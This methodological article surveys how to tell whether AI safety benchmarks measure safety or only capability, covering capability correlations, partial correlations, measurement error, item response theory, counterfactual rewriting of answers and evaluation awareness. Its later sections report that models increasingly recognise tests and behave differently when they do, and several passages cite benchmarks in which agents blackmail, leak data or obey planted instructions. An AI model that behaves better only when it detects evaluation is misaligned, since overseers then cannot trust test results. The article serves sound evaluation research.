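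Desai and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with ability benchmarks, though without calculating Ren and colleagues' capability score. They repeated the analysis separately for the 27 of their models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V4-flash. Rankings on four kinds of safety benchmark (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) correlated more strongly with rankings on ability benchmarks than with those on other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was small but did not shrink, at 0.04 among the older models and 0.06 among the newer ones. BBQ accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests, by 0.12 among the older models and 0.18 among the newer ones.

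Results on individual questions show the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted which questions each model would answer correctly, using either one ability number per model for a pair of benchmarks or a separate number for each benchmark. Separate numbers improved the prediction by an average of 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, both for pairs of ability benchmarks and for pairs of one ethics and one ability benchmark. A model's general ability therefore predicts its answers to ethics questions about as well as its answers on a second ability test.

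Results for AI agents are more mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer plan long tasks safely. Agents that followed instructions better were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. *LPS-Bench* suggests better instruction following, safety tuning and stronger reasoning as likely causes, but proprietary models may have all three, so the trend does not show which of them matter. The safety rate also excludes tasks that the agent failed to carry out.

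Wang and colleagues studied R-Judge, in which models read records of agents' actions and label them safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA. Accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. When the panel had only nine models, accuracy on the safe records had correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that it measured general capability.

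The range of models matters as well as their number. Ren and colleagues' panel runs from very small models to large ones, while a company choosing an assistant may compare only the strongest few. If the safety score rises in a straight line with capability and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation of $r$ on a wide panel becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

on a panel where the spread in capability is $u$ times as large. A correlation of 0.82 drops to 0.58 if the spread is half as large, and to 0.34 if it is a quarter as large. The same benchmark could then count as highly correlated on the wide panel and as weakly correlated on the narrow one, although each point of capability still has the same effect on the score. The formula applies to Pearson correlations, but rank correlations fall in a similar way.

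Repeating the analysis on current models also requires harder ability tests. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main panel, mostly for technical reasons, but ran GPT-4o on ten of the ability tests. It scored 100% on COPA and 95.8% on PIQA, two tests of common-sense reasoning. A test on which every model scores near the maximum cannot separate strong models from weak ones, and standardising the results would magnify small, mostly accidental differences.

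### When a property improves with scale

Ren and colleagues do not dispute that people benefit from greater safety even when it comes from greater capability. But they argue that if a benchmark captures a desirable property and correlates highly with capability, the property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers can contribute more by working on something else. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an essay presenting the study, therefore recommends working on problems that scale does not solve.

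This advice is reasonable for planning research but less useful for deciding whether to release a model now. It also treats a correlation among existing models as a forecast. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it can be high even when scores barely rise. If five models of increasing capability score 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5, the correlation is 1, yet the strongest model still fails almost 40% of the items. At that rate, scaling would take a very long time to solve the problem.

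A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* similarly argued that the slope of a benchmark's score against capability may be a better measure than the correlation, because a benchmark is only useful for safetywashing if its score rises a lot with capability. A co-author of the study replied that the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks, and had not thought closely about which was preferable.

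The paper mentions slopes in places. MACHIAVELLI scores, for instance, changed little from model to model, so the correlation of −0.50 reflects the order of models with similar scores. Reporting the weakest and strongest models' scores next to the correlation would make such cases easy to spot.

### What a low correlation leaves open

A low capabilities correlation does not show that a metric is good. Ren and colleagues say this themselves and repeat it when they discuss the bias benchmarks. For example, a metric that gave each model a random number would have a correlation near zero.

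Noise can also hide a strong dependence on capability. If a metric measures only capability and random error, and capability accounts for a share $s$ of its variance, its correlation with capability is $\sqrt{s}$. With $s = 0.16$ the correlation is 0.40, so a capability test with 84% of its variance from noise would be at the threshold for "low". Adding questions would make this test more reliable and raise its correlation with capability. An evaluator therefore needs to know how repeatable a metric's scores are before taking a low correlation as evidence that it measures something other than capability.

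Capability can also have opposite effects on a safety score that cancel out. A more capable model may recognise more harmful requests, which raises its score, and also write more useful answers to the ones it accepts, which lowers its score. The overall correlation between capability and the safety score could then be close to zero despite both effects.

Strong negative correlations need as much care as strong positive ones. The WMDP score has a correlation of −0.88 with capability, so it follows capability about as closely as the ETHICS score does, but in the opposite direction. The score is the inverted accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a weak model gets a high safety score because it knows little about anything. Ren and colleagues correctly conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, because a developer cannot improve the score by making a model more capable. But because the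 score still follows capability closely, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation when they test whether a benchmark belongs with a different group.

Refusals can weaken this correlation without changing what a model knows. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions, it refused 666, and they scored each refusal as a wrong answer. This capped its accuracy at 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the inverted scale, a capable model that refuses to answer would score almost the same as a weak model that does not know the answers.

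## Adjusting for capability without misleading yourself

When a safety score correlates with some other outcome, such as how well a model resists jailbreaks, both may simply be following capability. A partial correlation estimates how closely they are related apart from that. It is the correlation left between two quantities after removing from each the part that a third quantity predicts. For a safety score $S$, an outcome $Y$ and a capability score $C$, it is

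$$r_{SY\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SY} - r_{SC}\,r_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{YC}^2)}}.$$

The product $r_{SC}\,r_{YC}$ is the correlation that $S$ and $Y$ would have if capability were their only link and all the relationships were linear. The numerator is the actual correlation minus this product. The denominator rescales the difference to the variation in $S$ and $Y$ that capability leaves unexplained.

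The rank version ranks the models on capability, safety and outcome, then fits one line that predicts safety ranks from capability ranks and another that predicts outcome ranks from capability ranks. Each model has a residual from each line, which is its actual rank minus its predicted rank. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. The table shows this for five invented models.

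| Capability rank | Safety rank | Outcome rank | Safety residual | Outcome residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Safety and outcome ranks each correlate with capability rank at 0.8, so both regression lines on capability have a slope of 0.8. Both lines predict a rank of 2.2 for the second model, but its safety rank is 1, which leaves a residual of −1.2. Safety and outcome correlate at 0.70 before the adjustment, but their residuals correlate at only 0.17. The partial correlation formula gives the same value, $(0.70 - 0.64)/0.36$.

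Wang and colleagues rank the residuals again before correlating them, which would give a correlation of 0.30 here. On their panel of 18 models, the results from the two conventions differed by at most 0.08 in the three cases they compared.

### What agent-safety scores add to capability

Wang and colleagues' audit covered up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. It included R-Judge, AgentHarm, and two tests of whether agents obey planted instructions, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, which is too few to support a conclusion. The capability composite averages each model's standardised MMLU and GPQA scores, which is simpler than using a first principal component.

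They compared the safety scores with three outcomes. Task success is the share of 40 retail tasks that an agent completes in conversation with a simulated customer. Misalignment safety is the share of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios in which the model neither blackmails anyone nor leaks information. Jailbreak safety is measured with 50 StrongREJECT prompts, each placed in three published jailbreak templates.

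The first column of figures gives each outcome's ordinary rank correlation with the composite. The other columns give partial correlations that adjust for the composite, based on 19 to 21 models.

| Outcome | Capability composite, unadjusted | R-Judge, accuracy on safe records | R-Judge, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | InjecAgent, robustness | AgentHarm, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
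| Task success | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| Misalignment safety | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Jailbreak safety | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks, but no safety score had a detectable link with task success after adjustment for capability. This is weak evidence that no link exists. With 18 models, the test would detect a true correlation of about 0.62 80% of the time, and it would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about two times in three.

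The only large adjusted correlation is between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, at 0.72. Both measure much the same thing, compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as convergent validity, not as evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety is only 0.13.

Models that refuse almost everything would do well on both tests, which could produce the same correlation. Wang and colleagues checked this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Across 17 models, the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm safety and the tendency to refuse these prompts was −0.01, which makes this explanation less likely.

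An adjusted correlation still depends on how the benchmark scores answers. R-Judge's correlation with misalignment safety is 0.37 if the score counts only safe records and 0.04 if it averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records. On the 18 models that completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, accuracy on the unsafe records alone gives −0.46. None of these figures is statistically significant, and adjusting for capability doesn't show which one to believe.

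### How the panel affects the result

Across 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records was +0.02. Early in the audit, when seven models had scores on both benchmarks, it was −0.64. Models that did less harm then seemed more likely to mistake harmless activity for dangerous, which is a believable trade-off.

Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would reach 0.5 about as often, but with 18 models they would do so only about 3% or 4% of the time.

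Eighteen models provide less information than 18 independent ones would, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. OpenAI alone contributed six of the 22 models. If a developer's habits affect both scores, six similar models can look like six independent pieces of evidence when they reflect the same habits.

To allow for this, Wang and colleagues resampled developers instead of individual models. For a panel with eight developers, the procedure draws eight with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this for every possible draw. The middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

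For AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, the interval is 0.17 to 0.97, so the link appears to be positive, but its strength is very uncertain. For AgentHarm and task success, the interval is −0.79 to 0.23, which is consistent with no link or a strong negative one.

Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, so Wang and colleagues tried every pair of scores those models could have had. AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak safety stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation's interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero.

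The correlation between capability and misalignment safety weakened when Wang and colleagues added 19 models to their original 21. It was −0.44 among the original models, which suggests that the more capable ones were more willing to blackmail or leak. It was −0.16 across all 40 models and +0.07 among the added models alone.

The data are too imprecise to show that the link no longer holds in newer models. The estimated change is 0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.78. A different mix of developers does not seem to explain the change, since subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. Wang and colleagues had predicted that the new estimate would fall between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44.

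The larger panel also suggests a problem with the adjustment. A partial correlation adjusts for capability using one line fitted to all the models, but the correlation between capability and misalignment safety varied by developer, from +0.59 among eight OpenAI models to −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. These groups are tiny, so the exact values mean little. But if the slopes do differ, a single line removes too much of capability's influence for some developers and too little for others.

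### Error in the capability score

More models would make these estimates more precise, but they would not fix an inaccurate measure of capability. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, so ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths.

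The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance came from temperature and the rest was error. Two days with the same rating can therefore have different temperatures, so comparing them does not hold temperature fixed.

Suppose a safety score and an outcome each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and at 0.64 with each other. Since $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, capability accounts for the whole correlation between them, and adjusting for true capability would give a partial correlation of 0.

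An evaluator has only a composite with a reliability of 0.7. Random error reduces its correlation with the other two quantities to $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.7} = 0.669$. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.669^2}{1 - 0.669^2} = \frac{0.192}{0.552} \approx 0.35.$$

The safety score provides no information beyond capability, although it appears to. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would still leave a partial correlation of 0.15.

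Westfall and Yarkoni show that a larger sample makes this error more likely to pass a significance test. In the worked example, if the quantities are normally distributed and the models independent, a test at the 5% level would indicate a link beyond capability in about 29% of panels with 19 models, 59% of panels with 40, and 94% of panels with 100. Adding models makes the incorrect estimate of 0.35 more precise but doesn't remove the error.

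Errors in the safety score or the outcome usually weaken a real link between the two, while errors in the capability score leave in place part of the false link that capability creates. An adjusted correlation can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which measure is noisier.

Wang and colleagues checked the reliability of their capability tests in the usual way, by splitting each test's questions in half at random, correlating the models' scores on the two halves, and correcting for the shorter length. Reliability was 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA. These high values show only that each test measures something consistently. Both consist of academic questions, and an agent's safety score may depend on its skill at using tools. If the composite correlates with that skill at 0.84, it behaves in the adjustment much like a measure with a reliability of $0.84^2 \approx 0.7$, however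 consistent its questions are.

Measurement error in the capability composite probably does not explain the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. Such error leaves confounding behind only if capability is related to both scores, and the composite's correlation with jailbreak safety was only 0.08. Correcting for a reliability as low as 0.7 would raise that to only about 0.10. A skill that neither MMLU nor GPQA measures could still affect both scores.

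Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the error in each measure along with the relations between the underlying quantities. They tested this on data from 604 people who completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's extraversion score seemed to predict many behaviours independently of the other's, although both are meant to measure the same trait. In the models that accounted for error, the two scores almost never showed these independent effects.

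These models need several measures of each quantity to estimate its measurement error. If there is only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and checking where the conclusion changes. In the example, you would divide the composite's correlations by the square root of the assumed reliability before applying the formula.

| Assumed reliability of the composite | Corrected partial correlation |
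|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 (the true value) | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.42 |

Assuming too much error is as misleading as ignoring it. An evaluator who knew only that the reliability was between 0.6 and 0.9 could not tell whether the remaining link was positive or negative.

### Item response theory

Latent-variable models treat a trait such as capability or caution as something that nobody observes directly, and estimate it from many imperfect measures. Item response theory does this with individual test questions, called items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. In their version, the probability that model $m$ gives the answer that item $j$ rewards is

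$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's level of the trait, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. An ordinary pass rate weights both items equally, but the estimate of $\theta_m$ depends more on the item with higher discrimination.

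The method assumes that one trait accounts for the answers within a benchmark, that the answers are otherwise independent, and that each item works the same way for every model. It also needs a lot of data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted it separately to HarmBench results from two halves of their panel, without extra constraints, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised this to 76%.

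They estimated each model's trait separately for each benchmark, then used factor analysis to find how many underlying factors would reproduce the correlations between those estimates. For the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness combines HarmBench with two other tests of refusing harmful requests. It also includes an over-refusal benchmark, on which stricter models do worse.
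- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

A single average of the eight benchmarks would therefore count refusal strictness several times and partly cancel it with the over-refusal score. But the names of the factors are interpretations. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight that score answers by string matching, so the "contextual harm" factor may reflect the scoring method as much as the type of harm. In a post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers say that the factor names need more validation and that future models will need new item estimates, because the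 current ones come from their particular panel.

Item response theory does not by itself adjust for capability. If more capable models do better on a benchmark, $\theta_m$ will partly measure capability, and more precisely than the pass rate did. The truthfulness factor may be an example, since Ren and colleagues found that multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores closely follow capability. Separating truthfulness from capability would require including capability tests in the same analysis.

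The method can also show when a single score is too coarse to use for adjustment. Stewart and colleagues grouped 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models by estimated refusal ability, then compared them on individual HarmBench items. If one trait explained all the answers, the developer should not have mattered within a group, but it did on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when they grouped the models by refusal ability on the same kind of request as the item. Some of the apparent differences between developers may therefore have come from adjusting for an average of several traits.

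### A model that includes size

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that an ordinary factor analysis of test results tends to mistake a model's size for an ability. He proposes the structured capabilities model, which combines measurement error with the scaling laws that relate performance to size. If a model has $n$ parameters, its ability $k$ and its score on task $i$ are

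$$\text{ability}_k = w_k \log n + u_k, \qquad \text{score}_i = \sum_k L_{ik}\,\text{ability}_k + e_i.$$

The weight $w_k$ measures how much the ability grows with size, and $u_k$ is the part of the ability that size does not predict. The loading $L_{ik}$ measures how strongly the task depends on the ability, and $e_i$ is error specific to that task. Kearns first transforms the scores so that performance follows an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level expected from guessing and flattens near a perfect score.

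Kearns fitted the structured model to results from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. An ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was mainly a proxy for model size.

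His own comparisons suggest that it was the S-shaped curve that broke up the dominant factor, and that including size added little. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. Including size did improve the two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but three other measures of fit became slightly worse.

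Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict performance on new tasks. He left out one task at a time, fitted its relation to the abilities using the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an older method based on principal components. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

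Parameter count can be a poor measure of capability to adjust for, even though developers of open models publish the exact figure. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in Kearns's task scores. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, and much of the remaining correlation may come from general ability that parameter count does not capture.

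None of the 19 tasks measures safety, so the study does not show whether the method can separate safety from capability. Kearns also cautions that his model is purely observational, describing only which scores rise and fall together across finished models. He suggests that researchers would have to intervene on the models themselves to learn what causes the scores.

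## Changing one feature at a time to see what the score responds to

Finished models differ in too many ways at once for their scores to show which features affect the metric, and statistical adjustment removes only the influences that have been measured. An intervention avoids this problem by changing one feature while keeping everything else the same. In the two-variable model, interventions would reveal the metric's weights, 0.3 for the target and 0.7 for the nuisance, regardless of which panel is used.

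The place where the evaluator makes a change determines what it tests. Editing a model's saved answers tests only the scorer, because the model has already answered. Editing the prompt can also change the model's behaviour. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also alter that activity directly, without changing the prompt.

### The two-sided test

The basic test has two parts. The evaluator changes the nuisance feature while keeping the target property fixed to check that the score stays the same, and changes the target while keeping the nuisance feature fixed to check that the score changes. Neither part is enough alone. For example, a scorer that gave every answer 70 out of 100 would pass the first part but fail the second.

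Suppose a language model scores the honesty of four other models, A to D, from 0 to 100, and the evaluator suspects this scorer rewards a confident tone. One edit makes every answer sound confident without changing its content. Another replaces half of A's and B's answers with ones that contradict what those models believe, but keeps the tone the same. This second edit makes A and B the least honest of the four. The scores are invented.

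| Model | Original score | All answers made confident | Half of A's and B's answers made dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 74 | 68 |
| B | 68 | 80 | 66 |
| C | 61 | 75 | 61 |
| D | 55 | 63 | 55 |

The confident tone raises the average score by 9 points and moves A from first place to third. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.4. Dishonesty lowers A's and B's scores by an average of only 3 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is a failure because A and B should have dropped to the bottom, although an unchanged ranking would be a good result for the tone edit.

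The evaluator should report both the average change in score and the change in ranking, because a problem can show up in only one of them. If every score rises by 9 points, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed pass mark no longer represents the same standard. The average does not change if half the scores rise by 9 points and half fall by 9, but the ranking may change greatly.

The comparison of 9 points with 3 is fair only if the edits are realistic in size. An edit that makes answers far more confident than any real model's would exaggerate the danger, so the evaluator should match each edit to the differences found on the panel. Scoring the unedited answers twice is also useful because it shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

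### Edits that change more than they should

The main difficulty is that edits rarely change only one feature. Test designers can write matched pairs by hand, but editing thousands of existing answers usually requires a language model, and a model told to make an answer more cheerful may also shorten it or correct its spelling. These unintended changes can alter the score even if cheerfulness has no effect on it.

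*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting for this by rewriting each answer twice, first to switch the feature and then to switch it back, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites rather than using the original. If the rewriter always fixes spelling, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the spelling changes no longer affect the difference in scores. The paper studies reward models, which assign a number to an answer and serve as a stand-in for human preferences when developers train or evaluate other models. The method should also apply to other scorers that read text and return a number.

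Let $R(y)$ be the score of answer $y$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ be rewrites of it with and without the feature. For an answer that starts with the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)),$$

and for an answer that starts without it,

$$\delta = R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

The average of $\delta$ over all answers estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change on average if the feature alone went from absent to present.

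To test this, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, so that the irrelevant feature was correlated with a harmful one. The table shows a reward model's scores for two reviews when 30% of the words in the vowel reviews had typos. The last two columns give the apparent effect of starting with a vowel.

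| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect using the original | Effect using both rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the first review, the rewriter changed the opening word and corrected the typos. Comparing this rewrite with the original makes the vowel seem to lower the score by 2.0 points, but the whole difference comes from the spelling. The second rewrite changed the opening back but left the typos corrected, so the two rewrites score the same and the apparent effect disappears. Comparing the two originals would have suggested a larger penalty of 2.4 points.

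Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must be the same whether it adds or removes the feature, so it must be equally likely to correct typos in both cases. Second, those side effects must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If a cheerful tone raised the score by 1.0 in clean text but by 0.2 in text full of typos, a rewriter that always cleaned the text would give an estimate of 1.0, which is too high for original answers that contain typos.

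The first assumption is doubtful for some of the most important features. Suppose a scorer's ratings don't depend on length itself, but the rewriter adds a useful example worth 0.5 points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens one. The double rewrite would then give a length effect of 0.5. A rewriter that lengthened answers with empty repetition could produce the opposite error. Whether the added example counts as a side effect depends on what the evaluator means by length.

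### How well the double rewrite works

As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words in the vowel experiment, the effect estimated from the double rewrite stayed near zero, while the estimates from the raw comparison and from a single rewrite moved further away from zero.

They also tested the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose score should not depend on a review's length. They selected sets of 9,374 reviews in which length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The raw comparison gave large false effects. A single rewrite gave effects near zero that became slightly more negative as the correlation grew, while the double rewrite's estimates stayed the same regardless of the correlation.

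The evidence is less direct for reward models in actual use, because nobody knows the true effects. Raw comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" often reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons, in which longer answers also tend to be better in other ways. They also tested a reward model designed to have less length bias than an earlier one. They estimate that it improved less than it had seemed to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

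If they are right, a score that subtracts a length effect estimated by regression could also subtract some real quality. But the conclusion about length depends on the rewriter treating longer and shorter versions alike. The experiment with the sentiment classifier cannot confirm that, because the classifier does not respond to most of what a rewriter might add to a long answer, while a reward model may respond to all of it.

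The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o costs roughly $60. It works only for features that a rewriter can switch on and off, and someone has to read a sample of the rewrites to judge whether the intended feature changed. It also measures only the scorer, and a reward model's sensitivity to a feature does not directly predict how a model trained on its scores will behave.

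### Averaging over counterfactual versions

The two-sided test shows how much a score depends on a nuisance feature but does not remove that dependence. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) propose averaging a model's predictions over several versions of each input that differ only in the nuisance features. Their method comes from medical image classification, and they have tested it only there.

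Their classifiers estimate from a chest X-ray whether a patient has fluid around the lungs. An image generator produces 16 versions of each X-ray, showing how it might look if the patient were male or female and one of eight ages from 20 to 90. If $g$ is the classifier's predicted probability of disease and $\tilde{x}^{(m)}$ is version $m$ of the image, the averaged prediction is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g(\tilde{x}^{(m)}).$$

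They built classifiers with increasing amounts of bias and checked whether the error measures rose with it. In one series, they added 0.5, 1 and then 2 to the log-odds of disease for every female patient. The usual error on the original images barely changed at first, going from 0.444 without the bias to 0.445, 0.443 and 0.502. The error of the averaged predictions rose at every step, from 0.501 to 0.612, 0.629 and 0.677. Of the nine steps in three series, the usual error rose in 6.3 on average and the error of the averaged predictions in 8.3.

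A text version might average a scorer's ratings over rewrites of one answer. Suppose the answer scores 0.9 when long and formal, 0.8 when long and casual, 0.5 when short and formal, and 0.4 when short and casual. The plain average is 0.65. If the evaluator decides that 80% of realistic answers are long, the average becomes 0.77, so the result depends on a choice the evaluator has to justify.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measure stability without knowing which patients are ill. One measure is how much the predictions vary among the generated versions of an image. Another, the flip rate, is how often the decision on a generated version differs from the decision on the original. Because the flip rate compares an original with an edited copy, it is open to the same error as a single rewrite. In a test on images from a different source, it was 14.3% for the classifier without deliberate bias and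 only 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. Some of the 14.3% may come from flaws in the generated images. Variation among the generated versions is less prone to this error, because any flaw they all share is present on both sides of each comparison. The researchers advise using all these measures alongside checks of the generator itself.

### Evaluation awareness

A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, is a nuisance feature that no rewrite of a finished answer can remove, because it affects the behaviour that produces the answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations when it does not recognise a test and in 5% when it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

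$$20\%\,(1-a) + 5\%\,a.$$

A model that recognises 10% of the test cases as tests has a measured misbehaviour rate of 18.5%, and a successor that recognises 60% has a rate of 11%. The successor looks much safer, but both models misbehave 20% of the time in real use, where neither detects a test.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last, from clues such as inconsistent tool outputs and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models.

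The link with model size is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that awareness rises smoothly with parameter count across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested this on 11 models from three families and found no uniform trend. In two families, the internal signal was sometimes weaker in larger models.

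*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well models detect tests using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The best open model reached 0.714, below the human figure of 0.819. Evaluation awareness may therefore increase with each generation partly because developers change their training methods, in which case controlling for a capability score would adjust for it poorly.

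### Changing how much a scenario looks like a test

The simplest intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. In almost all the models tested, suspicion of testing appeared more often in the chain of thought, and measured bias fell. But the sentence also tells the model that someone will judge its behaviour, which could make it more careful even if it had already recognised the test.

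Infobae reports that a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

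The models' beliefs about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions planted in the data, perhaps because ignoring a planted instruction looks like ignoring a warning. The researchers call the matching between test and real cases approximate. They also did not assign the models' guesses at random, so the cases in which the models guessed wrongly may have been harder.

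*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds a similar split in Qwen3-32B, an open model. When the model's reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability, its compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. An average over all the cases where the model recognised a test would combine both kinds, so it could change if the mix of the two changed, even if the model recognised tests no more often than before.

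A different design makes the scenario more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted tests with simulations of ordinary use, and measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways, including how often the model said that it was in an alignment evaluation. In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in handcrafted tests. Realistic scenarios may also contain different tasks, so a change in behaviour between the two kinds of test could come from the tasks rather than from the model recognising a test.

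*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains why the task is hard to hold fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish its test transcripts from records of its own staff using a coding assistant. The case study acknowledges that the task alone may give a test away, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Making the task more plausible changes what the model is asked to do, and may also change the behaviour under test.

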